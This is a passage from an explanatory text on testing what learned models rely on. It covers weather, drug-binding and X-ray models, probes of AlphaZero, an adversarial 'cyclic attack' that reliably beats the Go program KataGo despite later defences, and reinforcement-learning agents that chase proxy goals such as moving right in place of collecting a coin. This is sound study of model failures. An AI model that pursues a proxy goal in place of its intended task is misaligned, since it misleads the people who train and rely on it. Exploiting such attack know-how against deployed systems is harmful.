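Learned models can produce storms that nobody has recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used one to search for small changes to the weather at the start of Hurricane Fiona in 2022 that would send the storm towards the US East Coast, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The resulting storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Planners might find such scenarios useful, but the storm never happened, so there are no observations to compare it with. The natural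 check would be to run the same starting conditions through a physics-based model.

### Predicting how tightly a drug binds without the protein

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body, usually in a hollow called a binding pocket. Chemists describe how tightly a molecule binds with the dissociation constant

$$K_d=\frac{[P]\,[L]}{[PL]} ,$$

where $[P]$ and $[L]$ are the concentrations of free protein and free molecule, and $[PL]$ is the concentration of the two bound together. Tighter binding means a smaller constant. The protein is essential because this number belongs to a pair. The same molecule might have a constant of 1 nanomolar with the protein it should block and 1,000 nanomolar with another protein. A model that received only the molecule would have to give the same answer for both.

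Networks that predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein have nonetheless scored well without information about the protein. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, Mikhail Volkov and colleagues trained separate networks on the molecule, the protein and the contacts between them. This was a retrained ablation, like the one with the covered eye photographs. The networks given the contacts did no better than those given only the molecule or only the protein. Looking up the most similar molecule or protein in the training data also worked well, so the researchers concluded that the networks were mostly memorising.

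This can happen because of how chemists collect data. They usually design a family of similar molecules for one protein and measure how tightly each one binds. A molecule's structure therefore indicates which protein it was probably tested on and roughly how tightly it bound. The molecule alone is a good proxy for the molecule and protein together as long as new cases come from the same families. It stops working when a chemist wants to know whether a promising molecule will also bind to the wrong protein and cause side effects.

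Researchers usually train networks that predict binding strength on PDBbind, a collection of protein–molecule structures with measured binding strengths, and test them on CASF, a benchmark that draws on the same collection. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber and colleagues (2025) compared the proteins, the molecules and the way they fit together, and found that nearly half of the test cases had a close counterpart in the training data. A crude method that averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training cases could compete with some published networks.

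They then removed the overlap, along with many near-duplicates within the training data, and retrained some of the best existing models, whose benchmark scores dropped substantially. A new network that Graber and colleagues had designed kept a high score after training on the cleaned data, but it failed when they left out the protein. That failure is what one would expect from the chemistry, and it makes the high score more credible, since the network evidently needed the protein to do well.

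Removing overlap between training and test data can improve models as well as reveal their weaknesses. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) had earlier divided the same collection so that similar proteins and molecules never appeared in both training and test data. They retrained four prediction methods on the divided data and tested them on structures published since 2020. Models that used the structure of the protein and molecule together generally did better after retraining.

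### Filling the binding pocket

Structure predictors take a protein's chemical sequence and a description of a molecule, and predict where every atom will be once the two have joined, a task called co-folding. On a standard benchmark, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its true position in 80.5% of cases, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. The figure was 93.2% when the program also received the location of the binding pocket.

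These programs receive the protein, but that doesn't guarantee that they use the parts that hold the molecule in place. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by altering the pocket. One of their examples was CDK2, an enzyme that helps to control cell division and binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They altered the protein's sequence in two ways:

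- They replaced the amino acids around the pocket with glycine, the smallest one. This removed most of the chemical groups that attract ATP and hold it in place.
- They replaced them with phenylalanine, which is bulky and greasy. This filled the space where ATP would sit.

A program that had learned the physics should have moved ATP elsewhere or reported low confidence. The programs mostly kept it in its old position, even when this made atoms overlap. The researchers also altered molecules by removing groups that take part in binding, and the programs again changed their predictions too little. *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, published by the researchers' own institution, the University of Basel, says that the team extended the test to hundreds of proteins. In more than half of the cases, the programs predicted the same structure as for the unaltered protein.

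The overlapping atoms in the phenylalanine version are a more serious failure than the glycine result. The programs have to put the molecule somewhere, because they can't output "it does not bind". With the glycine version, the old pocket might still be the least bad place, and ATP could conceivably bind there weakly. The researchers also inferred the right answer from chemistry, without making each altered protein in a laboratory. But two atoms can't occupy the same space, so the overlaps are errors whatever an experiment might show.

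The programs may fail partly because they also use the sequences of related natural proteins and, in some cases, known structures as templates. A dozen changes around the pocket leave most of that information intact, so the program can still identify the protein's family and put the molecule where that family normally holds it.

This would also explain why the programs do best on familiar cases. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy rises strongly with similarity to the training data, on every measure of success the researchers used. Recalling the family's usual pocket is no disadvantage when that pocket is the right answer. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested co-folding on 557 previously unreported molecules that bind to Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Co-folding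 predicted their positions better than DOCK3.7, a program that tries out positions and scores them with physics-based formulas.

A chemist could therefore reasonably use co-folding to fit new molecules into a well-studied pocket. But the altered-pocket test is a reason not to use it to study mutations. Tumours and viruses often become resistant to a drug because a mutation changes the pocket and the drug no longer fits. A program that ignores such changes would predict that the drug still binds.

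### Two networks and a titanium alloy

The third case is about measuring a metal. Ti–6Al–4V is a titanium alloy common in aircraft parts and medical implants. Its atoms can pack together in two ways, called the alpha and beta phases, and the proportions affect its strength. Engineers measure them with X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms a distance $d$ apart reflect X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ strongly only at angles $\theta$ that satisfy Bragg's law,

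$$2d\sin\theta=n\lambda ,$$

where $n$ is a whole number. Each phase has its own spacings and therefore produces bright reflections, or peaks, at its own angles. The relative strength of the two sets of peaks gives the proportions. The background between them says almost nothing about the phases.

In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks in *Communications Materials*. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, both networks trained first on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and last on the same 250 experimental diffraction patterns. Their training differed only in a middle stage, when one network also learned from simulated patterns.

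The two networks were similarly accurate in conventional tests. Attention maps, which are similar to saliency maps, suggested that the network without the simulations relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the peaks. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, as the refried-beans network showed, but Mehdi and colleagues also tested the networks' robustness and found that it differed.

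One plausible reason noise could predict an alloy's composition is that conditions change during an experiment. If researchers heat a sample while recording, the proportions of the phases change, and the detector's background may change at the same time. With only 250 patterns, a network could easily learn to estimate the proportions from the background. It would then fail on another machine, or on a sample with a different heating schedule.

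Simulations can break that link. *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from the same university by Yue, Mehdi and colleagues, used a program that calculates this alloy's diffraction patterns from theory. In a simulated pattern, the phases determine the peaks, but no accident of a particular experiment connects the phases to the background. A network trained on such patterns can succeed only by learning the peaks. Physics then shapes the model through its training data, much as it does in weather models.

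The comparison doesn't fully prove that the physics made the difference, because the network with the simulations also had more training on diffraction-like images. A third network could settle this by training on the same simulated patterns with the phase proportions shuffled, so that the peaks no longer gave the right answer. If it still relied on the background, the physical content of the simulations would probably explain the second network's success.

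More experimental data might also help. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V* trained networks on 3,008 experimental patterns, twelve times as many. On another 1,100 patterns, their estimates of the beta phase's share of the volume differed from those of conventional methods by an average of no more than 1.6 percentage points. The paper took this as a sign of remarkable reliability. But Mehdi's noise-reading network was accurate too, so the low error doesn't establish whether the networks in this study used the peaks.

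Known physics would make it easy to test whether any such network depends on background noise. An engineer could swap the backgrounds of two patterns without changing the peaks, and the output should stay the same. Or the engineer could halve the strength of the beta peaks. If an alloy is 10% beta, its pattern should then look like that of an alloy with 5.3% beta ($5/95$), and a sound network's estimate should fall to about that value. A network that depends on background noise would probably fail both tests.

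### How soon each field finds out

The three fields differ greatly in how long a bad model can survive.

| What the model predicts | What reveals an error | Roughly how long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather and storms | The weather that follows | Six hours to 15 days |
| Storms beyond the record | A storm of that kind | Years or decades |
| How a molecule binds | A laboratory measurement or a new structure | Weeks to months for each molecule |
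| Phases of an alloy | Conventional analysis of the same pattern | Hours or less, but only if someone does it |

Weather forecasters find out fastest whether a model is flawed, and at almost no extra cost, because agencies already measure the weather. A flaw in its daily forecasts would show up within days at thousands of places. This fast feedback gives the National Hurricane Center one reason to rely on a model that nobody fully understands. But forecasters would probably discover the model's weakness on unprecedented storms only during the disaster itself.

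In drug research, checking each prediction costs money, and chemists usually make and test only the molecules that a model ranks highly. If the model wrongly rejects a good molecule, they may never find out. Researchers therefore depended on benchmarks, which were quick to use but shared the training data's flaws. The best-known edition of the CASF benchmark dates from 2016, and Graber and colleagues published their cleaned data nine years later.

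The alloy networks could have the fastest feedback, since people can check any pattern by conventional analysis. But the networks are meant to save people from doing that analysis. Once a laboratory stops checking, a network that relies on the background could go on giving wrong answers until a part turns out weaker than certified. The laboratory could keep the feedback going with little extra work by conventionally analysing a small random sample of patterns, especially after a change of detector or heating schedule.

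When real-world results are slow to arrive, tests based on known physics can provide evidence sooner. Sun's group learned within one study how a model handles storms stronger than those in its training data, and Masters and colleagues found a weakness in drug-binding prediction without making any molecules.

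## Chess and Go programs that break expert principles

Chess and Go have exact rules and every game ends with a result, so it is easy to check whether a program wins. It is harder to find out why it wins and whether it would keep winning against opponents who play differently. AlphaZero gave up chess pieces for no visible return, and the evidence suggests that these sacrifices were usually sound. KataGo, which plays Go better than any person, missed a danger that beginners learn to watch for and lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

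### Why AlphaZero seemed to disregard material

Chess players learn early to count material, usually scoring a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Experts check the totals in almost every position, because extra pieces usually decide the game once the players have traded the rest.

In a sacrifice, a player gives up material on purpose. Most textbook sacrifices lead to checkmate or win the material back within a few moves. In a long-term sacrifice, the player gets something less tangible, such as freer pieces or an exposed enemy king, and may need many moves to turn it into a concrete gain.

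AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, became known for sacrificing pieces for long-term advantage. It had learned chess only by playing against itself, without human games or a table of piece values, and it beat the leading conventional programs. It may have ignored the material count, or it may have tracked the count but given something else more weight in those positions. We can't tell which from its moves alone. Similarly, an auditor who sees only a hospital's decisions can't tell whether a model gave a warning sign any weight.

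AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and assigns a probability to each possible move. The search uses these outputs to explore likely continuations before the program moves. The network's input shows where every piece stands but doesn't include material totals, so the network would have to compute them.

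### Reading the piece count inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for material and other human concepts in the network's internal states. When the network processes a position, each of its 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple formula that tries to calculate a concept from the activations of one layer:

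$$g(z)=w^{\top}z+b .$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each one a weight, and $b$ is a constant. The researchers took 100,000 positions from human games and calculated the true value $c$ of a concept in each, often with formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They then chose the weights that minimised

$$\sum_{n}\big(g(z_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i| .$$

The second term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. A probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then not be evidence about AlphaZero. The researchers did not change AlphaZero's network, and they scored each probe on 30,000 other positions.

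Probes could read many concepts from AlphaZero's network. From the tenth layer onwards, they accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Probes did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to calculate much of this information.

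*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier, longer version of the study, found that probes could read each player's piece count from every layer and even from the raw input. This is not evidence that AlphaZero learned about material, because the input already shows the pieces. The difference between the two players' counts is better evidence, because it became readable only after training and was easier to read in deeper layers.

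McGrath and colleagues also examined how material relates to the network's estimate of the result. They fitted the formula

$$\hat v=\tanh\big(w^{\top}c+b\big),$$

where $c$ now lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. At the start of training, the weights were close to zero. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, their ratios were close to the values in chess books. A program that had never seen those values had arrived at roughly the same ones.

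Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, examined games between versions of the network from different stages of training before he saw the other results. The version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. The version from step 64,000 beat the step 32,000 version 79 times, drew 20 games and lost one. It won partly through long-term sacrifices whose danger the earlier version underestimated. The version from step 128,000 sometimes accepted such sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra pieces.

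AlphaZero seems to have learned to count material before it learned to sacrifice it, and later to tell good sacrifices from bad ones. A program that ignored material would have trouble telling them apart. AlphaZero represents material, but other considerations can outweigh it. If a sacrifice gives up 3 points of material for an attack worth 4, the program should make it, but its estimate of the position would rise further if the lost piece were put back on the board.

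### Why a readable concept may not be in use

The probes alone would not have justified that conclusion, because they show that the network contains information about a concept, not that it uses the information to choose moves. One of Stockfish's concepts, called imbalance, adjusts the count for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last main layer, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's estimate. The network may have used imbalance in some intermediate step, or not at all.

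A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on new positions doesn't fix this, because the accompanying feature will usually be there too. The same caution applies to the piece values. In human games, the player with more material often got it by having better-placed pieces, so some of a knight's apparent weight could come from the advantages that tend to accompany an extra knight.

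The natural remedy, a counterfactual test, is limited because some concepts are impossible to separate. Taking a knight off the board to see how the estimate changes also alters which squares the other pieces can reach and how safe the king is. The 2021 version gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack, where changing one fact about the position forces changes to several others.

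Researchers can instead alter the activations that seem to carry the concept and see whether the output changes. This tests more directly whether the network uses the concept, but it can push the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output may be meaningless. A similar problem arose when the optic disc in an eye photograph was covered with a black circle, because the network's training images contained no black circles.

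A failed probe is also inconclusive. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's more elaborate material score, which adjusts for where the pieces stand, became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero may have come to value material differently from Stockfish, or it could equally have stored the same information in a form too complicated to extract with a simple formula.

### Looking for ideas that humans do not have

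McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that people had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first released as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably depend on something the program learned late. For each one, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with inferior continuations that the search had also examined. They then looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separated the two:

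$$\min_v \|v\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v^{\top}z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v^{\top}z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t .$$

The activations $z_t^{+}$ come from step $t$ of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ from the same step of an inferior one. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights keeps the concept simple. As written, the conditions also allow $v$ to be all zeros, so a working version must require the left side to exceed the right by some margin. For AlphaZero plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

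This produced many candidates, some of which described a single position or an idea that players already knew. Two filters removed most of them.

The first stage tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept. The researchers collected positions in which the same direction separated good continuations from bad ones. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

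The second filter measured novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns, $u_i^{\text{human}}$, from grandmasters' games and another, $u_i^{\text{AZ}}$, from AlphaZero's games. They then compared how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

$$\text{novelty}(v)=\min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\|^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\|^2 .$$

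A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error for every number of patterns $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

The novelty score depends on which games people have played, so it can't fully show what they know. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely reach a position where it works, or may have considered it and wrongly rejected it. The comparison also somewhat favours AlphaZero's patterns, because the researchers found the concepts in AlphaZero's games.

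### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, without a description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

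| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That error is too small if they calculated it across the 13 concepts, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but it is less certain than reported.

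Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random, which guards against bias in difficulty, but with so few puzzles the last set could still have been easier by chance. They acknowledge that the teaching may have prompted the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. Doing so might have improved their scores even if they learned none of the concepts, but Schut and colleagues argue that world-class players look for such moves anyway.

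The experiment with the student network suggests a control in which another group of grandmasters would study ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, with its preferred continuations, and then take the same final test. If they improved just as much, the particular concepts would have made no difference.

### A queen for a knight and a bishop

In one example puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster placed it on e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero moved it to g5, further up the board. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, where the grandmaster had put it, so White seems to have wasted a move.

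Black then castles, which puts the king behind the pawn that has just advanced. After some exchanges in the centre, White's queen stands on d4. Black moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a bishop to attack the queen. White could save the queen but takes the knight instead. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and then keeps developing its other pieces without immediately trying to win the material back.

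According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the final position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. If that pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. The plan therefore depends on the detour to g5, which provoked the pawn's advance. Since this one pawn move changes the queen sacrifice from a blunder into a good idea, the missing 3 points of material clearly still affect AlphaZero's evaluation.

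A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn near White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and called the plan in the second puzzle "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than people do, whereas McGrath and colleagues found almost conventional piece values. Both can be true because the conventional values are averages over positions from human games, while Schut's team looked for unusual positions in which strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed. A program can value a queen at about 9 points on average but at less in some positions.

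### Does teachability show that an idea is a discovery?

If a student can learn an idea from some examples and apply it to new ones, the idea must be a pattern that holds across positions, not a quirk of one position or random noise in the network. Grandmasters can also examine the examples by playing through a line and looking for the opponent's best reply, which they can't do with 16,384 activations.

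But a student can learn a shortcut just as easily. If one network recognises COVID-19 X-rays by the style of their text markers, another network can learn the same trick from its answers and apply it to new images from the same collections, and so could a radiologist. In the grandmaster study, both the student network and the grandmasters scored points by agreeing with AlphaZero, so if AlphaZero misjudged a type of position, they would have scored points for learning its mistake.

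AlphaZero's sacrifices have better support than that, because it used such ideas in games and won. Playing out a particular concept's test positions many times against strong programs trained in other ways would give stronger evidence that the concept is a discovery. One set of games would start with AlphaZero's move and another with the grandmaster's. If AlphaZero's move kept scoring better, the idea would be a discovery, whether or not people could learn it. This test is easy to run in chess because a computer can play thousands of games overnight.

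### A chess network that cannot see repetition

AlphaZero receives all the information it needs to count material, but another strong chess network does lack an essential input. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict how Stockfish 16 would rate each possible move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

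The network's input includes the current position but not the moves that led to it. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Suppose the network is a queen ahead and rates a rook move at 99%. If that move produces a position for the third time, the opponent can claim a draw, so the move is worth only 50%. The network still rates it at 99%, because its input is the same whether or not the position has occurred before.

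The network gets a little help from one input, a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, which it needs for a different drawing rule. After a capture or pawn move, no earlier position can recur, and a position can't occur for the third time until each player has made at least four moves since the first. A low count therefore rules out a third occurrence, but the network can't tell from a high count whether one is about to happen.

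AlphaZero doesn't have this problem. Its input includes the last eight positions and the number of times the current one has occurred.

The study's standard tests could not expose the fault, which appears only in complete games. Ruoss and colleagues discarded duplicate positions and gave each remaining one a single set of Stockfish ratings, so the ratings could not depend on the moves that led to the position. A network could match every rating and still draw a game it was winning.

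Ruoss and colleagues had to add a check outside the network. Before the program moves, the check finds any move that would cause a third repetition and sets its chance of winning to 50%, so the program will choose something else if it is ahead. This prevents the immediate mistake, but the program still can't plan several moves ahead to stop an opponent from steering the game towards a repetition.

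The fix was simple because the missing information was known and the rule that uses it is exact. KataGo's weakness was harder to fix because the program already had all the information it needed.

### The Go program that lost to a weak opponent

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Beginners soon learn to count a group's remaining liberties when it is under attack.

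KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang and others, describes a search for opponents that could beat it. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for winning. The adversary only had to find a way to beat KataGo, not become good at Go in general.

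The most effective strategy the adversary found is the cyclic attack. The adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring. The ring is usually large enough for its capture to decide the game.

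The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. KataGo could still lose even when it used ten million search steps per move. Yet the adversary is a poor player that human amateurs can beat.

Ratings can't describe this situation. Under the Elo system, which chess and Go players both use, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}} .$$

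A score of 97% corresponds to a lead of about 600 Elo points, so the adversary would have a rating far above KataGo's based on these games alone, but far below it based on its games against amateurs. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so a single rating per player can't represent all three results.

People can carry out the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. These wins also showed that KataGo was not the only program with the flaw.

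### Why strong play had not exposed the fault

KataGo had learned mostly by playing against itself, so both sides tended to mistake a vulnerable ring for a safe one and rarely attacked it. The capture that would have corrected the mistake almost never happened in training. Search probably helped so little for a similar reason. The network's estimates guide the search, so it spends little time on continuations that the network rates as hopeless.

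Strong human opponents were unlikely to find the fault either. The attack takes many slow moves, and anyone who notices it can defend, so it is a bad plan against a competent person. Professionals who played KataGo were trying to play well, which rarely produces such rings.

A good average can hide the fault, as with the rare warning sign in the hospital example. If a dangerous ring appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary games and KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent can create such a ring deliberately, and the adversary did so in nearly every game.

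### Defences that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and others, tested how well this had worked. Against a version from December 2023, a newly trained adversary still won 65% of games with another form of the cyclic attack. KataGo's developers then added positions from that adversary too. Tseng's team trained another adversary, which won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024, even though KataGo was searching 16 times as much per move as in the earlier test.

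These win rates are lower than the original 97%, so the extra training had some effect, and it probably made successful attacks harder to find. But KataGo had learned to handle particular kinds of ring better than it had learned the general principle. The new attacks used larger rings or different shapes inside them. Those differences hardly affect the correct play, so a person who understands one position can easily handle the others.

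*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. None withstood an adversary trained specifically to beat it. The failure of the third defence suggests that the original network's design was not the only cause of the vulnerability.

KataGo's fault also shows what can go wrong when teachability is the only test. A student network trained to copy KataGo's moves would probably learn to treat the rings as safe. It would then pass the test by agreeing with KataGo on new positions of the same kind, even though what it learned loses games.

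Adversarial search could have revealed the problem because it looks for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in ordinary games. It requires a fixed copy of the system, permission to query it many times and a clear definition of failure, all of which are easy to get in Go. Finding no failures is weaker evidence than finding one, since improved versions of KataGo resisted the old attacks and then lost to new ones.

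How much KataGo's weakness in judging rings of stones matters depends on the opponent. An amateur who uses it to review ordinary games will seldom see it give bad advice about a ring, but someone who enters it in a match against a player who knows the attack should expect it to lose games.

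## Game and robot agents that ignore the ball, the coin or the instruction

KataGo was trained to win, and its weakness was in judging positions. An agent can also learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. An agent here is a program that acts step by step in an environment, such as a game or a robot's workspace. Developers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, or by having them imitate demonstrations. If a trained agent ignores what its task is about, such as the coin it should collect or the instruction it should carry out, it may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

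### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles between them. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

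An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often by repeating the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them. A rule that only moved or jumped to the right, whatever was on the screen, got it in 55.5%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage came from avoiding hazards better. In one level, the agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

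Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it carried on through, so "move right" describes its behaviour better. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, had learned to give its highest values just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them.

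When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. But agents needed much more variety in a similar experiment by Langosco's team, with cheese near the corner of a maze. They kept using the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

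### Why reward cannot tell the two goals apart

Let $R$ be the reward the developers intended and $R'$ a substitute, such as a reward for reaching the end of the level. During training, a policy $\pi$ collects on average

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t R(s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action. If $R$ and $R'$ agree in every situation that can arise in training, then $J_R(\pi)=J_{R'}(\pi)$ for every policy. The training algorithm receives the same numbers whichever goal the agent is learning. A perfect score therefore can't reveal which one it learned, and neither can more levels of the same kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point.

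The reward doesn't distinguish moving right from seeking the coin, so the outcome depends on which the network learns more easily. Moving right is simpler than recognising a coin, and it is useful throughout the level.

Average reward is a weak guide when the agent's goal only occasionally differs from the intended one, because rare failures barely lower the average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. Regret is at its maximum in a level where the agent misses the coin completely, however rare such levels are. Agents trained this way were less prone to pursue the wrong goal than agents trained on random levels, though the method did not always find the ideal policy.

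The agent stays competent because it has to jump gaps and dodge monsters to reach either the coin or the end of the level, and training on varied levels makes those skills dependable. When the coin moves, the skills still work but serve the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or moves aimlessly.

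Their formal definition requires a low reward and a path $\tau$ through the environment that satisfies

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is following a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over many such rules. In a small grid world, the researchers scripted a path that went straight to the goal's old location, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation is impractical for large environments, but it shows that "goal" describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about what the system wants.

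Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use everything it has learned to bring about a bad result rather than only causing accidents.

### Pong agents that watched the other paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions people can read as a series of simple comparisons. One successful agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The built-in opponent always follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated in recorded play.

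The researchers then tested ordinary neural-network agents. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, agents that had been winning easily fell to the level of random play. Hiding the opponent also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself hurt performance, so a second test kept the opponent visible but held it still after it returned the ball. Performance dropped there too. Importance maps, which are similar to saliency maps, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

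Delfosse's team then removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained it. The new agent won by an average of 17.5 points, up from 17.2, and could also beat an invisible opponent. The first agent had relied heavily on an input with almost no value, in the sense used for the hospital committee.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the suspicion. Its agents learned a better policy against an opponent that always tracked the ball, yet the paper described them as unsuitable for playing against people. The opponent's paddle is a reliable proxy for the ball when the built-in program controls it, but this shortcut is unreliable against people, who follow the ball less closely.

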